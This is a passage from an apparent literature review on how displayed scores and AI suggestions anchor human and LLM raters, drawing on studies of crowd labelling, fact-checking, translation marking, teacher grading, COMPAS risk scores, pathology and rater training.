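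Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Majority uptake was between 81% and 87% for all three displays, so the disclosure can't have changed it by more than about six percentage points. Workers also found the suggestions about equally helpful either way. But the comparison was with suggestions that had no stated source, and some workers may have guessed that a machine was involved. The result doesn't show that they would treat a clinician's labels the same way.

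The suggestions also made the models score much higher. The researchers graded each model by comparing its labels with the crowd's majority vote, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises a model for missing labels and for adding wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against workers who had no help and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, tested the same way with its own suggestions, went from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the higher scores came from the change in the workers' labels.

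It is harder to say whether the workers were wrong to follow the suggestions. The unaided crowd found one theme, basing decisions on data, in 4 excerpts, while workers who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19. GPT-4 may have applied the label too freely, or the unaided workers may have kept missing the theme. Unaided workers agreed with one another only modestly, so their labels are a poor standard for settling this. Labels from the community workers, who had written the list of themes and labelled quotes from the conversations themselves, would have been a better standard.

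To check whether workers had stopped paying attention, the researchers mixed in test questions. Overall, 11.6% of the answers to these were wrong, with no significant difference between workers with and without suggestions. But the researchers had chosen questions that nearly everyone in a pilot had answered the same way, so the test could miss over-reliance on harder excerpts. The suggestions also did not save time. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although some of the extra time was spent on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

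### Verdicts on AI-written sentences

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, comes closer to the worker with the chatbot's answer, because its raters judged AI outputs and the researchers could check those judgments against a separate standard. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given real users and asked crowd workers whether each was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

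The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It does this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence is the share of runs that reach the most common verdict. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average unaided worker.

On most sentences, then, people had little to add. Jain and colleagues concentrated on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower and it was right only 60.5% of the time. They split a pool of crowd workers into ten groups of about 72 people, gave one group no help and showed each of the others a different selection from the AI's output. The table gives the workers' accuracy on the 280 sentences. (Figures marked "about" are conversions from the paper's regression coefficients and may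 be off by a couple of points.)

| What workers saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 43% | 69.8% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |

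Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall these workers were not significantly more accurate than workers with no help. Workers who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. This was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy.

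The published coefficients imply that workers who saw only the AI's verdict were between 53% and 57% accurate on sentences the AI got wrong. That is well below the 61.5% for unaided workers and close to the 53% for workers who also saw the AI's confidence. The difference from unaided workers was not statistically significant, but the study may have had too few people to detect an effect, so the result is not evidence that showing the verdict alone is safe.

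The pull of a yes-or-no verdict is the share of workers who ended up agreeing with the AI, out of those who would otherwise have disagreed. Among workers who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict, it was about 0.5 when the AI was right and 0.3 when it was wrong. Workers who simply copied the AI would have followed right and wrong verdicts equally, so these workers could partly tell which verdicts to trust, but not well enough. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 19 when it was wrong, so this display helps on average only if the AI is right more than about 56% of the time.

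A good clinician presumably meets that standard easily, as did the AI on the sentences where it was more confident. Across all 1,918 sentences, workers with help did better than workers without it but worse than the AI alone, so for most sentences an evaluator would have done better to use the AI's verdict without asking the workers.

Neither warnings nor a bonus prevented the over-reliance. The workers had read that the AI was still learning and could mislead them, and a caution appeared above its output for every sentence they rated. In a separate set of groups, workers could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided workers' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, so they were evidently trying harder. But workers who were offered the bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those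 sentences than unaided workers offered the same bonus.

#### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice at checking facts. Their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Workers who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence, got only 70.0% of the difficult sentences right, significantly fewer than workers with no help.

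This is roughly what the formula for the best weight predicts. As raters make fewer errors of their own, they should give less weight to an adviser whose accuracy hasn't changed, and these workers apparently didn't reduce it enough. An evaluator who tests a display of expert scores on new recruits may therefore get a result that no longer holds a few months later. (Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving the pool, since the researchers didn't follow the same individuals from one round to the next.)

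A wrong severity score could do more harm than a wrong verdict, because a worker who doubts a clinician's score has less to check it against. The workers given verdicts could look up the facts, and many presumably did. A wrong score could also do less harm, because a worker can adjust partway toward it but can only accept or reject a yes-or-no verdict.

### Error marks in translations

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) does include severity grades, although the raters were professional translators. They used Kocmi and colleagues' method, marking errors first and then scoring the translation out of 100. With AI assistance, a GPT-4-based system highlighted errors before the translator opened the text. The translators could delete or change these marks and add their own, but they were not given a suggested final score.

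The average score was 81.8 from translators who started with a clean text and 76.7 from those who started with the AI's marks. The number of errors changed far more:

| | Marks per segment | Share marked major | Penalty per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators alone | 0.45 | 37% | 1.1 |
| AI alone | 1.51 | 45% | 4.2 |
| Translators editing the AI's marks | 1.63 | 46% | 4.6 |

The last column applies the usual MQM points to the paper's published averages and isn't in the paper itself. By this measure, translators who edited the AI's marks were four times as harsh as translators who worked alone, and slightly harsher than the AI. They changed the severity of about 12% of the marks, and 60% of those changes were from minor to major. So they did not generally make the AI's assessments more lenient, even though its designers had built it to mark too much rather than too little. The designers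 assumed that deleting a false mark is quicker than finding a missed error.

Different translators did the two versions of the task, so part of the gap could come from one group being stricter. But the difference in strictness would have to be very large to produce more than three times as many marks.

The lower scores may well have been more accurate. The researchers compared both sets of scores with MQM ratings that other professionals had made for an annual translation contest without seeing this system's marks. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the translators who had AI marks and 0.24 for those who didn't. Both figures are low, as is usual for ratings of single segments, but the difference suggests that the marks revealed real errors that translators working alone had missed.

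To check whether the translators were still reading carefully, Zouhar and colleagues also replaced part of some translations with nonsense, such as a meeting postponed "squirrels are never", and made sure the AI left it unmarked. Translators with AI marks highlighted the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for translators without them. But they scored the damaged version lower than the intact one in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for translators without the marks.

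Translators became somewhat more willing to overrule the AI after seeing it miss a glaring problem in one of these damaged texts. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a damaged text and 73% in the document just after. It isn't clear how long this effect lasted, but the proportion of marks they accepted showed no steady rise or fall over the whole task.

Translators also agreed more when they had AI marks, with the correlation between two translators' final scores rising from 0.38 to 0.53. When the researchers calculated scores from the marks, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the larger rise to the pre-filled marks themselves and the rise in final scores to shared priming.

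When raters share one source of marks, they also share its preferences. A GPT-4 translation system ranked first both on the AI's marks alone and on the scores of translators who had edited those marks. That system may have been the best, but GPT-4 also produced the marks, and a model may score its own work leniently. A clinician's scores could carry a similar preference, for example for answers written the way clinicians write.

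### Suggestions learned from experts

The student study is closer than the others to the case of expert scores reaching non-experts, because its AI suggestions came indirectly from experts. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* trained a language model to imitate the labels that four experts (three social scientists and a language-processing researcher) had given to 200 German tweets. The experts labelled each tweet as supporting the government's Covid measures, opposing them, mentioning them neutrally or having nothing to do with them.

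The researchers assigned 21 social science students at random to three groups of seven. The first group worked unaided. The second saw suggestions from the model, which stayed fixed throughout. The third began with the same model, but in the second half the model also learned from each student's own labels. As a check, every student labelled 60 tweets the experts had already labelled, mixed in with 140 new ones.

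| Suggestions | Students' accuracy | Agreement between students (kappa) | Suggestions that matched the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0.48 | not applicable |
| Fixed model | 91% | 0.78 | 97% |
| Model that learned from the student | 83% | 0.65 | 94% |

The suggestions clearly helped the students, but the check tweets came from the same 200 that the experts had labelled to train the model, which probably explains why it did so well on them. On tweets held back from its training, it was right only 68% of the time. A student who accepted every suggestion from the fixed model would have scored 97% on the check, so the students who did best were in effect penalised for using their own judgement. Their rise from 71% to 91% closed about three-quarters of the gap to the model's 97%.

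It is less certain what students did when the model was wrong. Students with the fixed model accepted about 73% of its suggestions, and this rate hardly changed between the first half and the second. The researchers take the steady rate and the large number of corrections as a sign that the students remained critical. If the model was right about 68% of the time on new tweets, students who could tell good suggestions from bad would accept close to 73%, but so would students who rejected a quarter of the suggestions at random. Distinguishing the two would require expert labels for the new tweets.

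One student, in the group whose model kept learning, spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted nearly every label the model suggested. The researchers removed this student's labels from the dataset as faulty, which is reasonable if the aim is to build a good dataset. But a study of over-reliance will underestimate the problem if it leaves out its most reliant participant, and a rating platform would have to detect such raters itself.

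The four experts agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.54 on their 200 tweets, while students who saw the fixed model's suggestions reached 0.78 on the check tweets. The students had no training beyond written guidelines and are unlikely to have understood the task better than the experts who wrote them, so their higher agreement probably came from seeing the same suggestions. The experts had settled their differences before training the model, so the students saw none of that disagreement in its suggestions.

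The researchers then trained new models on each group's labels and tested them against the experts' labels. Models trained on labels from the groups with suggestions did better, and they concluded that the suggestions had passed the experts' knowledge on to the students. The labels certainly reflected the experts' judgements, but it is unclear whether the students learned from them, because no student labelled tweets after the suggestions were removed.

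### AI judges shown an earlier score

Language models now do a lot of the grading, and they can be shown a score from an earlier round, just as a worker can be shown a clinician's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested eight AI judges on 20 fixed answers, including summaries, code reviews and short pieces of fiction. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. They saw the answer alone, with a note that it was a revision, or with its attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4.

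Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the full block. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and one version of Llama's by 0.03. The eighth judge, another Llama, barely changed. Many answers were close to the pass mark, so the effect on decisions could be large. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

A further test used real marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories by whether they followed the rules, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. When they attached a wrong label to each of 219 messages that an older system had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. The share of messages to which it gave that wrong label rose from 11% to 19%, a pull of about 0.08. Of another 222 messages that the older system had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% when it didn't see the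 old label and 11% when it did.

The experiment can't establish that scores fell because the judges anchored on a low number. The block that contained the earlier score also contained an attempt number and had a different layout, so the effect of the score can't be separated from the effects of these other changes. Every earlier score was also a failing one, so scores would have fallen whether the judges moved towards the number or became stricter with resubmitted work in general. Being stricter might be sensible, since an answer that has already failed is more likely to be weak and the judges had no information showing that the earlier score was random.

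Two smaller tests on GPT-4.1 suggest that a block of text containing an earlier score can lower the model's ratings whatever the score is, and that the score's value can also affect them. For one piece of fiction, the average was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 with the note about revision and 4.36 with the full block. Nearly a third of the fall therefore occurred without any number, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, each extra point on the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the value caused this increase. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score removed the effect of its value, but the average still fell by 0.46 points when the block was present, about as much as before.

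Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided one of these problems by using both high and low hints. They asked three older GPT models to estimate quantities such as next week's share price or temperature. In all but 11 of 162 comparisons, answers were higher with the higher hint, which general strictness can't explain. However, many of the hints were informative, such as last week's highest and lowest share prices, so some of the shift in answers was reasonable.

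To isolate the number's effect in a grading task, an experimenter would need to change only the number or its label and keep the rest of the block identical. One group of judges could see an earlier score of 2, another an earlier score of 5, and a third the same digits labelled as something irrelevant, such as a batch number.

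## How the source, the task and the setting change the effect

Nobody seems to have shown several groups of crowd workers the same severity score for an AI output and attributed it to a different source for each group. That experiment would test whether they give a clinician's score more weight than one from a novice, an algorithm or a random draw. The closest experiments are about prison sentences, school marks and medical images, and most of their raters are professionals.

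### Who the number comes from

*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student played a prosecutor demanding a particular sentence. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months for the same crime. The anchoring index was about 8 / (34 − 12), or 0.36.

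In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the same three researchers told legal professionals in one experiment that the demand was random. In another, the professionals set the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had rigged. The average sentence for a shoplifter was five months after a low throw and eight months after a high one.

As with the wheel in the pain experiment, the whole three-month difference is bias. The source could still matter, though. A judge might change a sentence by three months in response to dice and by six in response to an experienced prosecutor, and measuring the extra change would require testing both sources in one experiment.

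Comparing separate experiments is a poor way to isolate the effect of the advice's source. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite several estimates of the weight people give to advice. Soll and Larrick found an average of about 0.3 for advice in general, Logg and colleagues about 0.45 for advice from algorithms, and Pálfi and colleagues about 0.54 for family doctors who used an AI system to assess cancer risk. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people may adopt an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's. That may be true, but the studies also differed in their tasks and raters, and probably in the quality of the advice.

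Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment that compared an AI label with a human expert label among laypeople. More than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no difference, although most people believed it. This fits the earlier finding that crowd workers followed suggested themes about as often when they knew the suggestions came from an AI. The label could matter more for a severity score, because people can assess the argument in a message for themselves, while a worker shown a 4 with no explanation has little except its source to judge it by.

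### Harsh and lenient marks

Teachers in Greece corrected a harsh mark less fully when they believed an AI had given it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an algorithm, then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

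| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 (lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger distance from the fair mark for harsh AI marks, is adjusted for the teachers' characteristics. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or 14%. Both differences are small compared with the distance found under either label. Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting, yet in the harsh case their marks were 1.4 points away from it on average even when the 5 came from a colleague. The 5 may have moved them almost halfway from the fair mark to the 5 (1.38 / 3 = 0.46). But every teacher saw a 5, so the study can't separate its effect from other reasons to depart from the count, such as thinking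 that some answers deserved more marks than others.

Whether the direction of the error matters is also less clear than the paper suggests. The estimate for lenient marks is imprecise, and its interval includes the 0.30 found for harsh ones. By a rough comparison, the two estimates are 1.4 standard errors apart, which could easily happen by chance. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference when they analyse both cases in one model, so the conclusion seems to depend on the method. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) had registered a plan, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. Its public part doesn't mention harsh and lenient marks, so readers can't tell whether the researchers predicted the asymmetry.

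#### Whether harshness looks like competence

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. After entering their marks, the teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness and three other qualities from −5 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much of the AI label's effect on harsh marks passed through each quality. Perceived ability accounted for 73% of it and perceived responsibility for 47%. (These add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each quality separately and the qualities overlap.)

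The ratings of ability don't fit this explanation well. Teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, but the gap was smaller for harsh marks. Their opinion of the AI was about the same in both cases, while their opinion of the colleague changed, so harshness seems to have made the colleague look less competent without making the AI look more competent. And if the AI label lowered perceived ability, a positive effect through ability would mean that teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought the grader was less able, which is the opposite of the paper's account.

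Goulas and colleagues call these results only suggestive. The order of the questions is another problem, because a teacher who has just left a 5 unchanged has a reason to think well of whoever gave it.

A crowd worker could have a better reason to respect a harsh score, because the worker may suspect that the clinician has noticed a hidden danger. The teachers had a list showing which answers were wrong, so they had no reason to suspect this.

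### A warning beside a risk score

COMPAS is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and many US state courts use such tools. Researchers showed 225 crowd workers short profiles of 40 real defendants and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. One group saw only the profiles, and another also saw the COMPAS scores. A third saw the scores with a warning, based on wording from the Wisconsin Supreme Court, that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

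Workers were right 54.2% of the time without scores, 51.0% with scores, and 53.5% with scores and the warning. These differences could be due to chance. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, so workers would have done better by copying it.

Neither the COMPAS scores nor the warning had a detectable effect on accuracy, so the warning had no measured effect to reduce. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far workers moved towards the scores, because gains on some cases can cancel out losses on others. A proper test would compare how far workers moved with and without the warning.

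A second experiment measured movement but did not test the warning. The researchers lowered every COMPAS score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, within limits of 0 and 10. Workers' own risk scores averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The displayed scores were never more than six points apart, so these averages imply an anchoring index of at least 2.08 / 6, or 0.35. The researchers report an average index of 0.57 across the 40 defendants. That looks high because it implies that the scale's limits reduced the average gap between displayed scores to less than four points, although averaging a separate index for each defendant may explain part of the discrepancy.

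This experiment has a lot in common with the case of the worker and the clinician. The raters were non-experts using a numerical scale, and the researchers changed a real score without changing the material the raters judged. But the score came from an algorithm, and the raters were predicting a person's behaviour rather than grading the harm in a text.

Researchers could repeat the study, showing raters the same shifted scores with and without a warning. The warning might have little effect, since Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers followed wrong AI verdicts even though a caution appeared above every verdict.

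### Ambiguity

Raters probably rely more on a displayed score when they find it hard to judge the output themselves. In the Greek study, the AI label's effect on harsh marks was 0.53 points among humanities teachers and close to zero among science and technology teachers. Goulas and colleagues think this may be because marking in the humanities is more subjective. But all the teachers had a list of correct answers, so the task wasn't very subjective for anyone. Each subject also had its own exercise. The effect was larger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and humanities teachers may have differed from the rest in ways like these.

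Santhanam and colleagues' experiment with chatbot replies doesn't support the idea either. The reference pulled ratings of readability more than ratings of coherence, though workers generally agreed less about coherence.

### Time pressure and experience

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

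The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without it followed the AI to the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues call this kind of over-reliance automation bias. The 38 cases were split evenly between estimates made with and without the countdown.

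The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The rate must be higher among experts who were right before they saw a wrong AI estimate. In another 29 cases, the AI led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one. Overall, the AI slightly increased the number of answers on the wrong side of 25%, but it reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

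Time pressure seemed to increase the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues treated each final estimate as a blend of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without a countdown and 0.48 with one. A separate measure of reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54, and that increase was statistically significant.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because the experts and the AI assessed the same tissue. Suppose an expert's first estimate was a careless mistake and the AI's was about right. The expert's second estimate would probably be closer to the AI's even if the expert never saw it. A countdown makes careless mistakes more likely, so it could raise the AI's apparent weight without making anyone rely on it more. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the study can't show how large this problem is.

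Relying more on the AI under time pressure may also be sensible, because advice deserves more weight when raters' own estimates become less reliable. Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made automation bias more severe, citing an average error in those cases of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. But each average comes from only 19 estimates, which varied widely, so the difference may be due to chance.

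Other evidence on time pressure is mixed. Röseler and colleagues found that it had no effect on anchoring in four studies. Rosbach and colleagues cite Zong and Guo, who found no effect in judgements of consumer prices, and Rastogi and colleagues, who found that people with less time adjusted less from an AI's predictions.

More experienced pathology experts relied on the AI less. The researchers divided years of experience into four bands, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. Relying less on AI may protect experts from bad advice, but it can also lead them to miss good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and didn't perform better with them on average.

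Experience doesn't always make much difference, though. When Northcraft and Neale varied the asking price of a house, the anchoring index was 0.41 for estate agents' valuations and 0.48 for business students' valuations. These results are too inconsistent to show how much more closely crowd workers would follow a clinician's score than experts would.

### Other people's ratings, distance and incentives

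In *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023) ran an online experiment in which 246 people rated a product's quality on a slider without numbers. Participants saw a range in which the true quality was equally likely to fall anywhere, so the best rating was the middle. Some also saw a suggested rating at the top of the slider, at the bottom, or at the average of their five-person group's ratings in the previous round. The range changed at random every round, so none of these suggestions contained useful information.

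Ratings were above the middle of the range by 2.7% of its width without a suggestion, 5.8% with a high suggestion and 4.9% with a low one. The high and low groups differed by less than 1% of the range, so the position of the suggestion made almost no difference. Having any suggestion on the slider may have raised ratings slightly for some other reason. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf instead conclude that high suggestions inflate ratings and low ones have no effect.

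The group averages provide better evidence of anchoring because they varied from round to round. Ratings moved towards them with a pull of about 0.08. The pull was 0.10 when the average was above the best rating and 0.02 when it was below, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that high averages matter more. In Lewinson and Katz's pain experiment, the low number had the clearer effect. Because a high consumer rating is praise and a high severity score is criticism, a tendency to inflate consumer ratings wouldn't show which severity scores workers follow more readily.

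Participants trusted the group averages more than the high or low suggestions. Only 7 of 50 gave the averages the lowest possible trust score, compared with 33 of 49 for the high suggestions and 28 of 49 for the low ones. People who trusted the averages more may also have followed them more, but the test for this fell just short of statistical significance.

The experiment also suggests that the effect may depend on how far off the anchor is. In one round, the group averages were close to the best rating, and 27 of the 50 participants accepted them unchanged. (The main analysis leaves out ratings like these, but Oezcelik and Tolksdorf report that including them doesn't alter the results.) They also cite Sugden and colleagues' finding that plausible anchors have more effect than implausible ones. Rosbach and colleagues' experts still moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, but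 by less. So a worker inclined to enter a 2 may readily accept a clinician's 3 but question a 5. The 5 could still change the rating by more points, because moving part of the way to a distant score can be a bigger change than moving all the way to a near one.

Anchoring occurred even when participants were paid for accuracy. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf's participants lost a cent for every pixel between their rating and the true quality in a round chosen at random for payment. The workers who saw shifted COMPAS scores could triple their $1 fee by getting more than 65% of their predictions right. Neither experiment had a group without these incentives, so anchoring might have been stronger without them. But paying for accuracy is unlikely to stop workers from following a clinician's score if they believe the clinician is usually right. If the platform also judges accuracy against clinicians' scores,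 the payment rewards workers for copying those scores.

### A rater's own earlier score

Workers who rate an answer before they see the clinician's score may anchor on their own first rating, as seemed to happen in Riva and colleagues' headache experiment. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, 2024) looked for this effect in a simulated peer review with 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students.

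All the reviewers assessed the same invented paper, whose main result was in an animated graph. For a random half of them, the graph was stuck on a frame that showed almost no improvement. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical error, had them reload the page and let them revise their scores. The other half saw the working graph from the start.

| Score | First score, frozen graph | Revised score | Working graph from the start |
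|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Strength of the evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of the reviewers who saw the working graph from the start, so the trial found no evidence of anchoring. Reviewers fully adjusted their ratings of the strength of the evidence and closed about three-quarters of the gap in the overall score. The remaining quarter could easily be due to chance with 54 people in each group, but the trial was also too small to rule out moderate anchoring.

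The correction was also easy to accept because the reviewers could blame the broken graph and change their scores without admitting a mistake. A worker who enters a 2 and then sees a clinician's 4 learns only that the clinician disagrees. This is closer to Riva and colleagues' experiment.

Peers' scores can still influence reviewers. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing those of fictitious colleagues, but also a trial at a machine-learning conference that found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions.

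### Capability scores for a whole model

A number attached to the model that wrote an answer may also influence raters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 crowd workers each use one of six language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Before they started, the workers saw a page with a model's name and its scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the workers, the page described a stronger model than the one they were using, and for another third, a weaker one.

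Workers who expected a stronger model first rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a weaker one rated it 4.79. They then used the model to recreate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms. Both groups' opinions moved towards the model's real ability, and the gap narrowed but didn't close.

The remaining gap is more striking than it looks because workers who expected too much were using weaker models on average, since nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest. However, Morabito and colleagues' main results include a significance test only for the gap before use, so it's unclear how confident to be about the remaining gap.

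The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's real capability. But GPT-5, not the crowd workers, graded that work. The experiment therefore shows how a score can affect opinions of a model, but it doesn't show whether workers would grade a particular harmful answer more leniently if they thought a top model had written it.

The description most clearly affected how people worked in the acronym task. Workers who expected a stronger model submitted acronyms that were about twice as close to the model's own wording. This was the most open-ended task, which fits the idea that expectations matter more when there is no clear standard, but it also always came last, which could have affected the result. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity from raters. This is easy to do, although some raters may recognise a model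 from its style.

### The factors compared

The last column gives a rough judgement of how close each experiment comes to non-experts grading the harm in an AI output.

| Factor | Direction found | Raters | How directly it bears on severity ratings of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert or random source | Sentences still moved towards the number | Judges and other legal professionals | Weakly: the raters were experts judging crimes |
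| AI label instead of a colleague's | Less correction of harsh marks, no clear difference for lenient ones | Teachers | Moderately: a mark on the item, but on students' work |
| AI label instead of a human expert's | No difference in persuasion | US public | Weakly: the messages contained arguments, not scores |
| Shifted risk score | Ratings moved towards it, with a pull of at least 0.35 | Crowd workers | Fairly directly: similar raters and design, but a prediction task |
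| Warning about the score | No detectable effect on accuracy, and no test of the pull | Crowd workers | Weakly: the experiment didn't measure the relevant outcome |
| Ambiguity | Possibly a larger effect, but the evidence conflicts | Teachers and crowd workers | Moderately: some of the tasks involved AI outputs |
| Distance from the rater's own view | Raters often copied nearby values and gave less weight to poor ones | Online participants and pathology experts | Weakly: neither study varied distance on its own |
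| Time pressure | The same rate of automation bias, but slightly more weight on the AI | Pathology experts | Weakly: experts estimated a measurable quantity |
| Experience | Less reliance on the AI among pathology experts, little difference in house valuations | Pathology experts, estate agents and students | Weakly: no crowd workers and no harm ratings |
| Incentives | The effects persisted, with no unpaid group for comparison | Crowd workers and online participants | Moderately: crowd workers are paid too, but not always for accuracy |
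| Other people's ratings | A small pull, and more trust than in other suggestions | Online participants | Weakly: the group averages contained no useful information |
| Rater's own earlier score | No significant anchoring | Computer science researchers | Weakly: the raters were experts and the correction was obvious |
| Capability scores for the model | The gap in impressions narrowed with use but remained | Crowd workers | Moderately: an AI system, but ratings of the whole model |

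## Training and adjusting non-expert raters with expert scores

An evaluator who has clinicians' scores for a few hundred answers can use them to teach crowd workers the scale before the job, check how well they apply it during the job, or correct their ratings afterwards. In each case, the workers rate new answers without seeing an expert score they could copy.

### Practice with scored examples

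The best-studied way to teach a rating scale is frame-of-reference training, which comes from research on job appraisals. As *Teaching raters to see* describes it, raters compare examples of different levels of performance, rate practice cases, get feedback in both numbers and words, and discuss their reasoning. In the calf case, a worker would rate the answer a 2 during practice, then read that a clinician gave it a 4 because a painful, swollen calf can mean a blood clot. The worker would learn only to be stricter from the 4 alone, but the reason might help them spot other answers that overlook an emergency.

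Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled studies of frame-of-reference training and concluded that it makes ratings more accurate. One of the largest improvements was in the correlation between a rater's scores and expert scores across the people being rated. Adding a point to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so trainees must have become better at telling good performances from poor ones, not just stricter. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* reports that trained raters' ideas of good performance were closer to a reference standard than a control group's, and that raters whose ideas were closer rated more accurately. These results suggest that trainees learn the standard rather than defer to the experts.

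The experiment in *Rater training* separated the effects of the method's parts. Making practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them increased the gain. The accompanying instruction made raters agree more, but it didn't make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. An evaluator who checks only whether trainees agree could therefore think a session had worked when it hadn't improved accuracy.

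Training doesn't always use expert scores. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* cites a meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt in which teaching people to observe behaviour closely improved rating accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations, though few studies have tested this. Some of the benefit of scored examples may come from raters learning to read more carefully.

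The evidence from clinical exams is less encouraging. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies, some of which reported modest gains in reliability or accuracy, while others found little change or only stricter marking. In a 1980 study, 18 examiners scored videos of students examining patients, and some then had up to two and a half hours of training. When they all scored the same videos two months later, the training had not significantly improved their agreement. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to training or no training before assessing trainees' stitches and knots. The training had no significant effect, though a trial of that size could easily miss a modest one.

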